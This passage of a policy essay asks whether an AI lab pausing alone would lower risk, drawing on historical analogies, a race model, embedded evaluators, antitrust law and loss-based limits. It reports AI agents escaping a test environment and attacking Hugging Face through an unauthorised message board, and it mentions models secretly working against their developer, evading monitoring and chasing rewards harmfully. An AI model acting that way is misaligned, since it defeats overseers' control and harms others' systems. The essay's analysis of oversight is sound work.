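TD's exit saved the bank from losses but did not prevent the crisis, and a bank too small to compete in these products could hardly have prevented it. A lab that pauses, by contrast, is trying to reduce a danger to everyone, and its shareholders receive only a small part of that benefit.

### Who could overrule the leaders, and when

| | Phillips & Drew | BP | TD Bank |
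|---|---|---|---|
| Who could overrule the leaders | UBS, as owner | the board and shareholders | the board and shareholders |
| How long the restraint lasted | about five years under Dye | under three years before the first retreat, four and a half in all | still in place when the crisis came, two to three years later |
| Results in the meantime | among the worst in the industry | weaker shares than Shell and Exxon | better shares than other Canadian banks |
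| What happened to the leader | Dye left days before the peak | Looney left over a scandal; his successor left after dropping the target | Clark was still in charge in 2009 |

Dye's clients could not dismiss him, but they could leave, and UBS feared that the rest would follow those who had. At BP, the pressure came from shareholders, who could replace the directors. Customers hardly mattered, because drivers don't choose a petrol station by its owner's production target.

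An investor like Elliott would have much less influence at Anthropic, where a separate trust elects most of the board. But that trust cannot stop customers from leaving, so Anthropic is more exposed to the kind of client losses Phillips & Drew suffered. Its customers would probably leave sooner, too, since many software developers take up a new model within weeks, while trustees waited years before they moved a pension fund.

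A lab could improve its chances by telling customers and investors in advance how long a pause should last and what would end it. Dye could not do this because nobody can predict when a crash will come, and each year without one made him look more mistaken. A lab that paused to finish a particular piece of security work could set a date and report its progress, but one that paused until it understood its models better would have much the same problem as Dye.

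The lab might also never be vindicated as Dye eventually was. Share prices fell, which showed that he had been right and moved his old firm to the top of the performance tables. If a pause helped to prevent a disaster, customers would see only that the lab's model was older than its competitors' models.

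## Would one company's restraint lower the risk to everyone?

Even a lab that kept its staff, customers and investors through a pause might not have made anyone safer. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that the world needs, as quoted by Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

### The argument against pausing alone

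The full argument has five premises:

1. If one leading lab pauses, its rivals carry on.
2. One of those rivals takes the lead.
3. The new leader is less careful than the lab that paused.
4. The paused lab loses its influence over the industry and its access to the most advanced models for safety research.
5. No other lab follows its example.

If all five are true, pausing alone makes a disaster more likely. But the change of leader does no harm if the new leader is just as careful as the old one. And if other labs pause too, the lab is no longer pausing alone.

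### Would rivals carry on and take the lead?

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published an open letter asking all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Felstead points out that tens of thousands of people signed it but no lab paused. This is only moderate evidence about whether other labs would follow one that paused alone, because no leading lab had stopped first. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer of 2026, but each was mainly reacting to its own incidents.

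Theorists disagree about what rivals would do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which companies race however large the possible catastrophe is, provided the winner gains a big enough advantage. A company that waits gives up the prize but still suffers if another company causes a catastrophe, so even the risk of an enormous one gives it little reason to wait.

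*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is often against a competitor's own interests, because the prize may be smaller than it looks and racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If that is right, the labs' situation is closer to a stag hunt, in which each would hold back if it trusted the others to do the same, than to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the others do. A leader that stopped would then give its rivals one less reason to hurry. Much depends on whether the first company to build an extremely powerful system could stop the others from catching up, which nobody knows yet.

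An American lab that paused for six months would very probably lose its lead, since Amodei says the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But he also says they are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker, so another American lab would probably take the lead. Amodei's objection that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first is a better argument against a much longer pause, or one by all the American labs.

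The new leader might also advance more slowly than the old one would have. Amodei concedes that a company in front "accelerates the field", so its absence should slow the field at least a little.

### Are the rivals less careful?

Felstead notes that each lab may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. They cannot all be right, and each has a financial interest in thinking itself more careful.

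In the worst known incident, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI in July 2026, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. About 95% of the agents were running an unreleased OpenAI model. This supports Anthropic's view that it is the more careful company, but Amodei warned against treating the incident as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. OpenAI paused some training in response and later cancelled a model.

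Other large labs accept some outside scrutiny too. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot study of the dangers from AI agents that companies use internally. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and investigates incidents, published the study as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Taking part doesn't prove that a lab is careful, but it is some evidence that more than one lab is trying to be.

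The difference in care is probably larger between the leading companies and those further behind than among the leaders themselves. But the companies further behind are less likely to take the lead during a six-month pause.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much these differences matter. Suppose three labs are competing to build the first extremely powerful AI system, and the danger depends on which lab builds it first.

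| Lab | Chance of being first | Chance of disaster if first | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% | 4.0% |
| B | 35% | 15% | 5.25% |
| C | 25% | 25% | 6.25% |
| Total | 100% | | 15.5% |

Lab A, the safest, now withdraws, and the other two labs split its 40% chance of being first in proportion to their own chances. B's chance rises to about 58% and C's to about 42%, which raises the total risk of disaster by almost four percentage points, to 19.2%.

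A's withdrawal would leave the total risk unchanged if it made the others about 19% safer, cutting B's risk from 15% to about 12% and C's from 25% to about 20%. If all three labs had been equally risky, withdrawal would not have changed the total. In general, a lab that withdraws raises the total only if its own risk is below the average, here 15.5%. B's withdrawal would raise the total slightly, to 15.8%, while C's would reduce it to 12.3%.

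A pause is less drastic than a withdrawal, and whether it helps can depend on what the lab does with the time. Suppose A stops for six months, its chance of being first falls from 40% to 30%, and it uses the time to halve its own risk to 5%. The total risk is then 14.9%, slightly lower than before, even though B and C have not changed. If A learns nothing during the pause, the total is 16.4%, which is higher than before.

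The example also leaves out when the first extremely powerful system arrives. If A is the fastest lab, its withdrawal delays that system, and safety research in the meantime might make B and C less dangerous.

### The race model

The example treats each lab's risk as fixed, but a lab may cut corners because its competitors are close behind. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this behaviour in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013 report; 2016 journal article).

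In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

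A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety *s* by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by *μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to the team, where *e* is the level of enmity. But with *n* teams, it has a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and then the cut only makes its own AI more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that formula gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when there are more of them or when enmity is greater.

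When teams know their own capabilities, the most capable team always wins. If they also know everyone else's, a winner with a lead of *Δ* over the runner-up chooses a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, because it takes as many precautions as it can without being overtaken.

The table uses the model's formulas with *μ* set at 2. The percentages are chances of disaster, which are useful for comparing situations but not as forecasts.

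| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Three teams, enmity 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Three teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |

Extra teams usually increase the danger. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when teams know only their own capabilities and gain little by cutting corners, because a larger group is more likely to include a very capable team that can be careful without losing the race. They were surprised to find that knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous, and that the danger is always lowest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself.

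The effect of a withdrawal depends on which team leaves, even though the danger is lower with two teams than with three in every column. Suppose there are three teams, enmity is 1 and everyone's capabilities are known. If the leader withdraws, the runner-up wins, and its lead over the third team is on average the same size as the old leader's lead. The chance of disaster stays at 53%. If the runner-up withdraws, the leader has much more room to be careful, and the chance falls to 19%.

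In this version of the model, a leading lab's departure therefore doesn't make the remaining teams any more careful. A lab in close second place could do much more good by dropping back. OpenAI and Anthropic have changed places within a year, so each might sometimes be the close second.

The model also leaves out much that matters to a real lab. All its teams have the same attitude to safety, so it cannot be used to test whether the new leader would be more reckless by nature. The race happens only once, and no team can persuade or copy another, or ask a government to intervene.

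### Influence and research access

Amodei calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He was arguing for a slower pace, but his remark also weakens the claim that a lab must keep building stronger models to do useful safety research. A paused lab could still study the models it had already trained, and six months is a short time for that work.

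Over two years the loss would be much more serious. Rivals' models might develop dangerous abilities or behaviors that the paused lab's older models didn't have, and the paused lab's researchers would need the rivals' permission to study them. METR gets some such access without building frontier models, but the labs decide how much it sees, and they might show a former competitor less.

The lab's influence would probably fade in a similar way. A leading lab that paused would get wide attention at first, and Amodei admits that a company in second place can still push others towards better practices. But attention would move to whoever had the newest model, and a second pause would not surprise people as the first did.

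### Did anyone copy Anthropic?

The best recent test of whether one lab will copy another is Altman's promise to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab with access similar to an employee's. He made it on 12 September, the same day Amodei made his. Amodei wanted the evaluators to check whether Anthropic followed its own safety practices, report incidents and examine its training methods. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

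The promise was a real change for OpenAI. In June, its communications and legal teams had needed to approve what METR (2026) published about the model GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture for the work and already ran a joint business group with it, although a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

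METR's arrangement with Anthropic is stronger. By mid-October, six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remained off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators have weaker terms. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

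In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Readers can see which kinds of evidence are missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

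OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, nine weeks after Altman's promise. The details come from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Lasts four months; Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
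| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Lasts six weeks; no publishing of results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's own researchers |

None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, though such checks were a main purpose of Amodei's original proposal. They also cannot read the company's internal Slack messages. Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired called the agreements a retreat from Altman's promise. The researchers are in a dispute with the company, but the terms OpenAI published support their claim.

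A rival copied Anthropic's promise within hours and carried out a weaker version of it within about two months. By early October, leaders of several big labs had also signed an accord at the White House promising independent outside audits. Anthropic's example was not the only cause, because the attack on Hugging Face had already put OpenAI under pressure. Evaluators also slow a lab down very little, and a rival would give up far more by copying a pause. When CVS stopped selling cigarettes, its competitors had a good reason not to follow, because they could sell cigarettes to its former customers.

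Governments could also make rivals more careful, though politicians seem much more willing to supervise the labs than to slow them down. President Trump responded to Amodei's essay by rejecting a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook", according to the newsletter writer Alberto. But the White House then organised the accord on audits, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into AI labs, and Amodei reports that the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

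Nobody can say whether all this has made Anthropic's rivals 19% safer, the amount needed in the worked example. It came after a dangerous incident and a widely read essay, so it is weak evidence of what a pause would achieve. Still, the premise that nobody follows seems too strong, at least when following requires little sacrifice.

### Building a lead and spending it on safety

Instead of pausing now, a lab might stay ahead until AI becomes more dangerous, then use its lead to slow down without being overtaken. The race model partly supports this plan, because in it a winner with a larger lead takes more precautions.

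Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next big training run is a small example of restraint. As part of the same safety effort, the company fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. That count doesn't measure how serious the vulnerabilities were, but a lead can give a company time for this kind of work.

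Leads may be too short to allow a long delay. Gemini 4 Carbon lost first place on Artificial Analysis's index to Claude Fable 5.2 within about three weeks. Released models are an imperfect guide to the size of a lab's lead, because labs keep stronger ones to themselves. But a lab whose true lead was under a month would lose it by delaying for six weeks.

Amodei's proposals suggest that a lab can exercise only limited restraint on its own. He wants a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, compared with Anthropic's own 14 days. A lab with a three-month lead would lose it by waiting 90 days alone.

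Building the lead can also be dangerous. Suppose lab A in the worked example speeds up and raises its chance of being first from 40% to 50%. If B and C behave as before, the total risk falls from 15.5% to 14.6%. But if they respond by cutting corners and become about 10% riskier, the benefit disappears. A lab that plans to use its lead to slow down later also has to recognise when to do so, just when its investors and staff will have the most to lose.

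### Promises that depend on rivals

A lab can avoid acting alone by making its restraint conditional, as Anthropic did in June when it offered to slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same. Anthropic thought a credible pause would need several well-resourced labs in more than one country, with rules for what starts it, what ends it and who decides.

Promises of restraint would work well if the labs are in a stag hunt, because each lab mainly needs reassurance that the others will hold back too. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab would still gain by secretly carrying on, so it would have to face a penalty for cheating.

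Felstead describes a more detailed plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Labs would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, who would stop developing similar models. The developers would resume work once they had investigated the danger and met agreed safety standards. In one version, each lab would sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and decide when everyone must pause.

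Embedded evaluators could help with verification. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle confirm to each that the other had stopped, without revealing technical secrets. Its current access to OpenAI, which covers one training run, is far too narrow for that. An auditor would have to see how a lab was using all its chips, including any it rented under another company's name.

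### Antitrust law

The Sherman Act, America's main law against cartels, bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements, but they normally treat agreements to limit output as illegal whatever the justification. Felstead argues that a formal joint pause might be treated this way, because the labs would be agreeing not to develop or release products. The notifications, inspections and penalties that make a pause credible would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

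A safety defence might fail. An association of engineers once told the Supreme Court that price competition would lead to dangerous structures, and the court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of antitrust law. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to arguments about catastrophic risks from AI, but a lab's lawyers would still have to warn of years in court and triple damages.

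A lab that pauses alone makes no agreement with its competitors, so its pause raises little concern under antitrust law. American labs that agree to pause together may be sued, even though Anthropic thinks a joint pause would help and a lone one would be useless.

Altman and Musk supported Amodei's September essay on the day it appeared, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so soon afterwards. Within a week of the essay, on 18 September, four consumers filed the first lawsuit, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements, treating Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety talks would need a legal waiver, and Altman had said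 OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs present these statements as evidence that both men knew the legal risk. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

The case may fail, since supporting an essay is very different from agreeing to stop a training run. But it gives companies a reason to be vague in public, and a conditional commitment has to be specific to be useful.

Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the biggest labs from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that the labs could follow official 2014 guidance that lets companies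 share technical information about cyberattacks. That guidance does not settle whether they may agree on how fast to develop AI.

Lawyers disagree about how much legal risk the labs face. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the labs created their own legal problem by talking about slowing down. He says in Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* that they could have presented the plan as joint work on safety procedures, with later releases as a side effect.

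A law would be the simplest solution. If Congress required every lab to stop at a defined level of danger, the labs could all stop without conspiring. The law would also bind competitors that would never have stopped voluntarily, as the Montreal Protocol did before DuPont gave up CFCs.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower perplexity means better predictions. Developers would promise not to go below a certain level until they had met a specific goal for understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. They could then move to the next limit.

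In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki published figures for the company's own models. The logarithm of perplexity, also called loss, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. He thinks this measure will stay informative when ordinary tests have become too easy.

Altman and Greg Brockman developed the idea eight days later. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that labs need shared standards so that the more careful ones do not fall behind. The company says it pauses and makes other safety decisions without knowing whether rivals apply similar standards, and that its September pause had "a real competitive cost".

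Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. But he doubted that loss could serve as a limit by itself, pointing out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it measures a model after pretraining and misses what the model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. The table gives his comparison of four OpenAI models, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index.

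| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warns that developers could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to chase rewards in harmful ways. He would combine several checks, including tests of finished models, direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, embedded auditors and a delay before a new model helps to build the next.

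His objection is good, though OpenAI never proposed using perplexity alone. A shared limit would also need a shared test, because loss depends on the text a model has to predict, and OpenAI uses its own text.

Limits of this kind would avoid some of the problems of a lone pause, because a lab would know in advance where it had to stop and its rivals would have to stop at the same point. But the limits would help only if companies such as Google and Meta adopted them too. Labs that jointly chose a limit might also face the same antitrust claims as labs that jointly paused.

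OpenAI and Anthropic have already accepted a risk by publishing their figures. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's figures give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. In the race model, such knowledge makes a disaster more likely, because a leader that sees a rival close behind takes fewer precautions. Labs need this information to verify a shared limit, but if they publish it and then fail to agree on a limit, they may have made the race more dangerous.
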